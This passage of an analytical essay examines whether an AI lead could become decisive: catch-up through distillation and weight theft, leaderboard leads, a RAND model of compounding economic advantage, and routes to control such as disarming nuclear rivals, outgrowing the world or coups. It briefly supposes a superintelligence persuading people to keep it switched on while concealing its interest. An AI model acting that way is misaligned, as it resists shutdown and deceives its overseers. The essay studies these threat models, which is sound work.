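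He thought Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, and he noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if a thirty-year lead was enough to win in the industrial era, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough when progress is ten to a hundred times faster. Leads of that size are common among technology projects.

People had often told Kokotajlo that no project could get so far ahead, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secrets, and ten rivals have 60 secrets each. Together the rivals hold 600 secrets, but each can use only 1,060 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If more ideas mean faster research,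 the leader's margin over each rival grows, even though the leader produces a small share of the world's new ideas.

This works only if the secrets don't leak and the leader can afford to keep them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, since the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. On affordability, he pointed to DeepMind, an AI company that had lost perhaps a billion dollars a year while its parent company covered the losses.

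In the comments on the post, Christiano disputed the financial part of the argument, saying that companies that license their technology earn money for more research, so a company that hoards its technology will fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors could support a hoarder for a few years. But if AI is making the economy grow very fast, a few years is a long time, and investors who receive nothing in the meantime may end up much poorer than those who backed companies with products. Kokotajlo conceded much of this, but suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project. Another commenter proposed that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The largest AI companies now do roughly this.

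Another criticism was that the thirty-year margin comes from great powers, which were already a large fraction of the world. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income has to double about seventeen times before it matches the rest, so most of the explanation must be about how it gets through those doublings. Another commenter doubted the German example because an army built for 1939 would soon have run out of fuel in a world whose industry could not supply it.

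These critics all missed the mistake that Kokotajlo later considered most serious. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage"), written around the start of 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 120 secrets and a follower gains access to 10 new ideas a month, the follower is a year behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a month and can make up the 120 in about five weeks. The leader would then need 1,200 secrets to stay a year ahead.

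If all of a project's progress comes from its own work, the secrets do multiply in this way. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, though, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

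One commenter suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas after all, but the leader would still fall far short. By the original historical standard, it needs thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace, or 3,600 in this example, and it has 120. Its stock of secrets would have to grow thirtyfold whichever unit we use.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he didn't entirely give up its conclusion. He guessed that a single company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He noted that Christiano found such a lead plausible for a major world power and doubted it only for something as small as a company. The disagreement is therefore largely about what share of progress the leader makes itself and keeps.

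### How followers catch up

Knowledge spreads most easily through publication. A paper that describes a new training method lets rivals use it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. Even an announcement without details helps, because rivals learn that the result is possible and worth funding. Researchers who change employers bring more knowledge than any paper contains, including which promising ideas did not work. A company can stop publishing at any time, but it can't easily stop former staff from using what they know.

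Followers can also learn from the outputs of the leader's model through distillation. The follower sends the model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes fewer resources than discovering good answers by trial and error, and it doesn't require access to the leader's weights. The leader can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts, limiting use and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but can't stop it altogether while selling answers to the public. Distillation works best for catching up, since the answers contain only what the leader's model can already do.

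A rival could catch up faster by stealing the leader's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with suitable chips could run the model at once and put its copies to work on research. The gap would close immediately but could reopen, because the weights don't contain the training data, the training code or the leader's plans for its next model. A thief who also took the code would be better able to keep up.

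Bostrom thought a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. In Grace's reading group, one commenter asked why a spy with the code could not simply run it. Another replied that the code might not suit the rival's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to conclude that its own technology would not overtake the leader's. These are reasons to expect some delay, but hardly many months for a government that has prepared for the theft. If that government steals the model just before the crossover, it may remove the leader's advantage just as that advantage was about to become most valuable.

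Followers could also pool their work. In the example with ten rivals, a coalition that shared everything would have up to 1,600 ideas against the leader's 1,100. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form and harder to keep secure, because a single leak from a large group could give the leader the benefit of its research. He thought two or three alliances of similar strength were more likely than one alliance against the leader. Christiano imagined a less formal arrangement, in which companies share technology by selling it to one another and a leader that refuses to sell has less money to buy what it needs. A secret research alliance requires much more trust among its members than a market does, though neither requires complete trust.

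### How leaders stay ahead

Secrecy may become easier as AI takes over research. Human organisations leak partly because employees get angry, take bribes or accept better offers. Bostrom pointed out that the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own, so there would be no disgruntled staff for a rival to poach. He assumed the parts would be perfectly loyal, which is also the second step of the copies claim. Even without that assumption, a company has fewer possible informants if only fifty people understand its newest methods than if a thousand do.

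A company that keeps its best model internal prevents rivals from distilling it or learning what it can do, and can still use it to develop the next one. Christiano's objection to hoarding was that the company loses revenue, but it can reduce that loss by selling an older or weaker model.

Unlike an idea, a chip can serve only one project at a time. A follower that learns a new method overnight may still need months or years to get the hardware to use it at full scale. One of Kokotajlo's commenters compared this to battleships. A new design gave its inventor only a brief advantage because every country with good shipyards soon copied it. Countries without shipyards could not copy it even if they understood the plans. A leader in AI can therefore lose some secrets and stay ahead if it has much more computing power than its rivals. American export controls on advanced chips are an attempt to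 maintain that kind of lead over other countries.

Revenue connects these advantages, because sales of a better model pay for more chips, which help build the next model. RAND, an American policy research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that such loops have made effectively permanent. Such a lead is harder to build while investors are willing to fund rivals.

### Leads up to mid-2026

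OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder, reporting the same analysis, says the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

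Progress has sped up, but by much less than stays at the top have shortened, so leads have shrunk in capability as well as in time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At those rates, a year at the top in GPT-4's time corresponded to about 8 points of progress, and seven weeks now corresponds to about 2.

This count goes up even when a company replaces its own best model. Scores that Epoch AI published with a comparison of open and closed models show which company led. OpenAI led with GPT-5 from August 2025. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and lost it to GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. In April, OpenAI replaced its own leading model with GPT-5.5 Pro. The lead changed companies four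 times in under four months, each time between OpenAI and Google.

The margins were also tiny. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.7 points above the previous best model, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.1 points above Gemini. Epoch's uncertainty range for each of these scores is about ten points wide, so the order of the leaders could easily be wrong. It would be fairer to call several companies level, within the accuracy of the test, than to treat each new record as a case of a rival catching up.

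Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, up slightly from the three months that Epoch found in October 2025. It also gives an average gap in score of 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with a four-month lag because the frontier takes more than six months to rise 8 points at its recent pace. Individual models can lag by more than the average. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that closed models had passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro.

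The gap between countries is even larger. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. This gap has persisted, which is some evidence that followers can't copy everything, but it doesn't show whether chips, money, secrecy or something else keeps them behind.

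Bostrom's one-year takeoff scenario gives a rough idea of what these lags would mean. In it, the AI goes from the crossover to strong superintelligence in the last three months, so a rival less than three months behind would pass the crossover before the leader finished. At that finish, a rival seven weeks behind would be well past the crossover, one four months behind would be a month short of it, and one seven months behind would be four months short. The leading American companies would then go through the explosion together, while open-model developers and most Chinese companies would miss its decisive part. If the final stage took two weeks instead, even a rival seven weeks behind would be too late, whereas all of these rivals would be in time if it took two years.

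### What public releases hide

The index can include only models that Epoch or others could test, and its dates are mostly release dates. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while a second finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in May. Judged by release dates, the second company appears to be a month ahead, although it is three months behind. The first company can also use its model for research between January and June. This does happen on some scale. If Willison's guess is right, OpenAI's staff were using the model that became GPT-6 Astra for weeks before the public could.

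Release dates also reflect competition. Epoch's table lists both Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex as released on 5 February 2026. This may be a coincidence, but companies that watch one another have good reason to time their announcements, and a company with a finished model in reserve can respond to a rival within days. The top spot could therefore change hands often because the race is close, or because a leader releases just enough to stay competitive.

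Cryptography offers a precedent for a completely hidden lead. Academic researchers published the main ideas of public-key encryption in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s but kept them secret, so for years nobody could have detected the gap by comparing published work. An AI lead of the same length would be harder to hide, because outsiders can partly observe the enormous numbers of chips and the large amounts of electricity needed to train the largest models. They could less easily observe a better algorithm running on the same chips.

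An index can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. The follower may train its models specifically for the kinds of test in the index, or imitate a leader's answers without acquiring the skills behind them. For the race claim, the important skill is doing AI research, which a general index measures only indirectly. Two companies with equal scores could differ greatly in how much their systems speed up the next round of development.

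Most of these distortions would make the public gap smaller than the true one, but if every company held its models back for about the same time, the delay would not distort the gap. To measure the true gap, outsiders would need to know when each company's internal models first reached a given level and how much computing power the company then gave them for research. Auditors inside the companies could record both without publishing their methods.

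## What does a formal model of a leader and a follower show?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND to work out what makes a lead grow or shrink. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and he ran it 4,000 times with different assumptions. The gap between the blocs closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, it grew until the leader's income per person was a hundred times the follower's. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions, but the equations are simple enough to see where each result comes from.

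Sytsma says a bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. This depends on where the lead is heading rather than how large it is now, so a bloc that is 20 per cent ahead can have the advantage even if one that is five times ahead does not. The condition is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because it doesn't assume that wealth would bring control.

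### Three gaps

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs: technology (how productive their AI and other methods are), deployment (how much work they give to AI) and hardware (chips, data centres and power). Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which buys more hardware and allows still wider use. Meanwhile the follower imitates the leader, markets fill up and rivals build their own data centres, all of which shrink the gaps.

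He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of zero means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap, so a leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment has four times the income.

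### The two-equation case

The simplest case has plenty of hardware and fast investment, and it begins after the leader's initial head start has ended. If X is the technology gap and Z is the deployment gap, then

dX/dt = (λx)X + βZ

dZ/dt = ρX + (λz)Z

Sytsma's λ and β are unrelated to the λ and β in the earlier research equation. Here λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. At −0.14, imitation alone would halve the gap in about five years, while a positive value means that the gap adds to its own growth. The same effect for the deployment gap is λz, the strength of learning from deployment is β, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment.

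Both gaps close if λx + λz is below zero and βρ is smaller than λx × λz. We can derive the second condition by holding the technology gap at X until the deployment gap settles at Z = ρX/(−λz). Substituting this into the first equation shows that the technology gap then changes at a rate of (λx + βρ/(−λz))X. When λx and λz are both negative, this rate is negative only if βρ is less than λx × λz. Otherwise, the deployment gap adds at least as much to the technology gap as imitation removes.

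Sytsma gives sample values for several imagined futures. In his "scaling wall" future, AI progress stalls and advantages fade quickly. Both self-feedbacks are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The self-feedbacks sum to −0.5, which is below zero, and their product, 0.0625, is greater than βρ, which is 0.005, so both conditions hold. If the leader starts with about 1.5 times the follower's level in both technology and deployment, ten years later it is only 6 per cent ahead in technology and 8 per cent ahead in deployment.

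In his "development flywheel", both self-feedbacks are −0.2, so either gap would still fade on its own. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, while the product of the self-feedbacks is only 0.04. From the same starting point, each logarithmic gap doubles in about a year. Doubling the logarithm squares the ratio, so the leader goes from 1.5 times ahead to about 25 times ahead in three years. No AI in this example improves itself directly. The lead grows only because use improves the technology and better technology increases use.

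### When chips run short

The flywheel would soon need more hardware than the leader has. The leader can then deploy only what its chips allow, and the gap depends on the rate at which it turns income into new hardware. Sytsma calls this rate μ and the hardware gap's self-feedback λh. With fast investment, the gap grows if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). The flywheel still meets this condition, with 0.09 against 0.02, but its logarithmic gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one.

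A shortage of chips can also reverse the outcome. Sytsma's "stable gap" example has all three self-feedbacks at −0.15, with β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4. It would diverge with unlimited hardware, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225, but it converges when hardware is scarce and μ is 0.05, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. The half-life is around 32 years, so the gap seems to persist throughout a 20-year simulation.

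In the same example, the lead grows again if μ rises above about 0.064. Sytsma scales μ to roughly match the share of national income going into AI infrastructure, so raising that share from 5 to 7 per cent in this example would turn a slowly fading lead into a growing one. Slow investment mostly affects timing. Income at first reflects only 70 per cent of the technology and deployment gaps, and reflects the rest as capital builds up.

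### The simulations

Sytsma fixed capital's share of income at 0.3. For each run, he drew every other parameter at random from a range, with all values equally likely.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
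| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology's effect on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Income turned into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | Output of an AI worker relative to a person | 1 to 16 |
| δ | Yearly depreciation of capital | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Yearly push to each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 |

The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. This is different from lead time. During the head start, outside advantages such as better laboratories or looser regulation push the gaps apart, and afterwards they fade. At the top of the range, a 24-month push makes the leader about seven times better in each dimension before any feedback. Sytsma ran 500 simulations for each head start with fast investment and another 500 with slow investment. These are the percentages after 20 years:

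| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

A hundredfold gap after 20 years means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Sytsma chose a hundredfold gap as a marker of extreme inequality, and using fiftyfold instead changes the share of runs that reach the threshold by only about one percentage point. In the remaining runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower at the end.

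A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed how often it grew. The equations are linear, so the size of the starting gap does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. The small differences in the share of runs where the gap closed are about what chance would produce with 500 runs in each group.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma counted every run with a positive λx in this group, even if other feedbacks helped. Another 80 runs reached that gap by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the flywheel alone, since flywheels tend to run into the hardware limit. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold mark, and the others took longer. Even the faster group was far slower than what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, which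 lasts minutes, hours or days.

### Can the follower still intervene?

Sytsma also reran the cases that reached a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. He tested two policies, each at three strengths. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on platforms.

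Neither policy did much against self-reinforcing technology. Full-stack denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 3 per cent of runs at its weakest and 11.5 per cent at its strongest, while containment always prevented it in less than 1 per cent of runs. When the strongest denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average.

In runs without self-reinforcing technology, denial prevented the gap 30 per cent of the time at its weakest, 68 per cent at medium strength and 93 per cent at its strongest. Containment prevented it 10 to 19 per cent of the time. This group has only about 80 runs, so a single run changes these figures by more than a percentage point.

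Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where the strongest denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because the strongest denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, while strength made a threefold difference when denial began at the fivefold mark.

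The policies do little against self-reinforcing technology partly because the model assumes weak ones. Even the strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50, so denial will seldom make it negative. A real policy might do more, or the follower might be unable to carry it out. To deny chips to a bloc five times richer than itself, a follower would need to control something the leader could not easily replace.

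### How much the ranges decide

The percentages are shares of the parameter combinations Sytsma chose to try, not probabilities. The range for λx matters most. Five-eighths of it is positive, and every run with a positive λx diverges within his other ranges, so his choice of range guaranteed that about 62.5 per cent of the runs would diverge. A range from −0.30 to 0.10 would have guaranteed only 25 per cent.

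The results differed sharply with the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and nearly four-fifths of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, about one in twenty reached that gap and more than half converged. With unlimited hardware, only about one in seven of the runs with a negative λx would have converged, which suggests that scarce chips caused most of the convergence in the simulations.

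Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on Eth and Davidson's work on automated research. Software that doubles in efficiency every six months grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, and he supposed that automation quadruples this rate, adding 4.2. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after imitation. The result is 0.53, which he rounded down.

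This calculation gives a steady difference in growth rates, which would add about 0.5 to the logarithmic gap every year. But a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow at a yearly rate of half its current size. The two rates are equal only when the gap is 1, where the leader is 2.7 times ahead. Ten years later, steady growth would bring the gap to 6, while compounding growth would bring it to 148, putting the leader about 10^64 times ahead, which is impossible for any economy. The linear equations put no limit on the gap, so they can show that a small gap starts to grow but are a poor guide to how large it becomes.

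Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some of the diverging cases would converge and the rest could settle at a very large but finite gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a gap can settle in a simpler model, where the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If, to use invented numbers, the leader gains three points a month, the follower gains one by itself, and learning closes 10 per cent of the gap, then the gap settles at 20 points, where the leader's extra two points a month equal what the follower learns. For the gap to keep growing, the leader's pace must rise as it gets further ahead, which is what a positive λx means.

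A follower also learns less from the leader as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind therefore needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops completely.

### What the equations leave out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly in every job, but in an appendix he considers the case where people are still needed. A deployment gap can then produce a smaller or larger income gap, depending on how much AI each bloc already uses, and the difference matters less once AI does most of the work in both blocs. Imperfect replacement could therefore change the timing of a decisive advantage without ruling it out.

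In other models where AI can do people's work, the follower can gain on the leader. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates production in China and the United States. The United States keeps its lead while AI assists workers, but once AI agents produce things independently, the number of agents matters more, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can expand fastest.

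Sytsma also leaves out alliances, most trade and sudden breakthroughs, and he assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. In his simulations, a leader that lost control of its AI would still count as a winner as long as its economy kept growing.

His central comparison holds despite these limits. Whether a small lead grows depends on how strong the feedbacks are relative to imitation and other losses, not just on the size of the lead. The hardware result also broadly holds. Scarce chips can slow a leader down, but they can also protect it if it reinvests enough. Dominance without self-improving AI is possible, though rare within the ranges he uses.

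Leading AI companies now stay at the top for less time than they used to, which suggests that λx is negative among them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) similarly reports that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. It finds no evidence that having a stronger rival by itself predicts a better next model, so diminishing returns may explain the pattern better than copying.

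But Sytsma keeps λx constant for 20 years, while the race claim depends on it changing. People still do much of AI research, and λx could rise as AI takes over that work. Whether it would become positive depends on the returns to research and on how much knowledge still leaks to rivals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how automated AI research is, so λx could turn positive some time before anyone outside the leading companies could tell.

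## Would a technical lead become control over everyone else?

A project far ahead in AI would still have to turn its lead into power over countries with their own armies, money and governments. It could try to disarm them, outgrow them or win over the people who run them. Each route requires more than a better model and takes time, during which rivals can respond.

Being much stronger is often not enough to gain control. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States failed to get the outcome it wanted, despite being far more powerful than its opponents. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. An industrial country could easily conquer the island, but outsiders stay away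 because they have little to gain and would not accept the deaths. The lead a project needs therefore depends on what its leaders are prepared to do. A government that wants to spread its values without causing harm it finds morally intolerable needs a much larger lead than one willing to kill millions.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

Nuclear deterrence protects even the weaker side in a conflict. Katzke and Futerman observe in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but won't risk losing a major city to try. AI would therefore give a decisive military advantage only if it stopped a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate.

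*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at all mental work, might disable a rival's nuclear forces. AI could search intelligence data for warheads, missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons could then destroy them or the systems that command them. But the attack would have to be almost perfect. In an invented example, a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it fires. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent each, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

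A better model might find submarines in data that navies already collect. But an attacker would still have to build sensors, drones and interceptors, position them without alarming anyone, and trust them to work the first time, since nobody can rehearse an attack on an entire nuclear arsenal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon speed up weapons production enough. A cyberattack on command systems would need much less manufacturing, but the attacker would have to get into isolated military networks and might not know whether the attack had worked until the war began.

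*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that the targets of such attacks could defeat them with countermeasures, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The paper adds that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. A leader could therefore frighten its rivals into a war before it could disarm them.

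The United States was the only nuclear power for about four years after 1945. In Katja Grace's reading group, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, so it would probably have survived and overrun the rest of Europe. We can't know who was right, but the monopoly alone did not give the United States control of the world. That would have required more bombs, enough aircraft to deliver them, and a government willing to use them.

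### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might instead grow so large that others can no longer compete. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that the country leading in AI could do this without attacking anyone. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would accelerate. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

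In his simplified version, each economy grows hyperbolically, so the larger one pulls further ahead:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose the world splits into two blocs that don't trade with each other, one with 60 per cent of output and the other with 40. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger produces 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the larger produces 98 per cent.

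Countries that trade with one another grow as a single unit. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if every country got the same AI at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can win alone. Davidson thinks an early lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70 per cent, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent. One historical case is weak evidence for that number. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could win more easily than a single country.

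No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. But a side that depends on the other for chips or chipmaking machines would lose more, and if that side is the leader, its share could fall below half.

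Davidson takes diffusion more seriously. AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American company could earn a lot by having its AI teach German workers to build robots in German factories. The robots, and whatever they built next, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks this would most likely come about through the United States and its allies extending their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The government might also block sales after a small group seized power.

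A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that research would leak much less once AI did it. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This addresses spying but not the German factory, where the new technology leaves the country because selling it is profitable.

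The proviso about attack is also a large one, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. In Grace's reading group, Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than let it take the world's resources without serious consequences. In Sytsma's simulations, even self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to produce a hundredfold gap in income. Rivals would have plenty of time to consider force over such a period, but much less if the economy doubled every few weeks.

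Expanding into space might make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could dwarf every economy on the planet. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. If it could take only 60 per cent, expansion would preserve its dominance without increasing it.

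### Persuading people to give way

Political persuasion would require fewer factories than other ways of gaining control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could simply persuade people to leave it switched on. But changing a government's policy on its own survival would probably take more than one successful conversation, because the leader would have to reach the right people repeatedly, keep their trust and conceal its own interest in the outcome. Rivals could ban the leader's services or check its advice with their own AI, which might be good enough for this even if it were slightly weaker.

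A leader can also offer others benefits in exchange for their cooperation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy. The coalition would need enough computing power to serve its partners, and sharing would spread some of the technology it was trying to keep to itself. It might end up with what Mateusz calls a privileged bargaining position, where it still has to compromise.

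Taking power at home may be easier than defeating other countries. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to overwhelm foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their own country, and make a coup much more likely to succeed. They might be a company's leaders or part of the security services. They would not have to defeat a foreign nuclear arsenal, and with obedient AI running the government, they would need fewer officials and soldiers to cooperate.

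### Many steps, none of them decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the race has a finishing line, in the sense of a level of AI that beats anything weaker. If we number levels of capability from 1 upwards, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. To dominate its rivals, it would have to stay many levels ahead of them, while they had repeated chances to catch up, including by stealing its model. On this view, the seven-week leads at the public frontier would give the leader little control over its rivals.

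The objection is weaker in a fast takeoff, because the leader might pass through fifteen levels before the follower passed through one. Some military capabilities may also have thresholds. A navy that can find nine of a rival's ten submarines still faces retaliation from the tenth, so the small improvement that lets it find the last one could matter more than all the earlier improvements.

### Sabotage and deterrence

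A country that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, no government would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect rivals to disable its project through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

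Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but see several weaknesses. Well-defended projects might resist sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system in secret. And destroying large data centres would not stop progress in algorithms, which would eventually allow smaller, scattered computers to do the same work. Deterrence could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.

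Rendall and colleagues also question whether governments would attack in time. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, but by then it might be too late. A government could notice a year-long takeoff and agree on a response, but it might not manage either if the takeoff lasted only a week.

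### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman use the danger of attack in a broader argument against racing. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to build one. China can keep up if it can spy on the project, and may attack if it can't.

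They consider three ways to avoid this danger of war and object to each. If China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, the United States would have no need to race. If the United States tried to hide its progress, its power use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. If China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. The first objection is the weakest, because China could be unaware today and racing in three years, which a supporter of racing might take as a reason to start early.

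The same assumptions imply two further dangers. A project would need extremely rapid progress to beat rivals that have advanced AI of their own, which would leave little time to work out how to control each new system. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have power over their own country as well as over others, and the race could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

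Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if the other holds back but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, both get 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone is worth 9, that threshold rises to one in two. If racing alone is worth more than 10, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A supporter of racing can therefore accept the model but put a higher value on winning.

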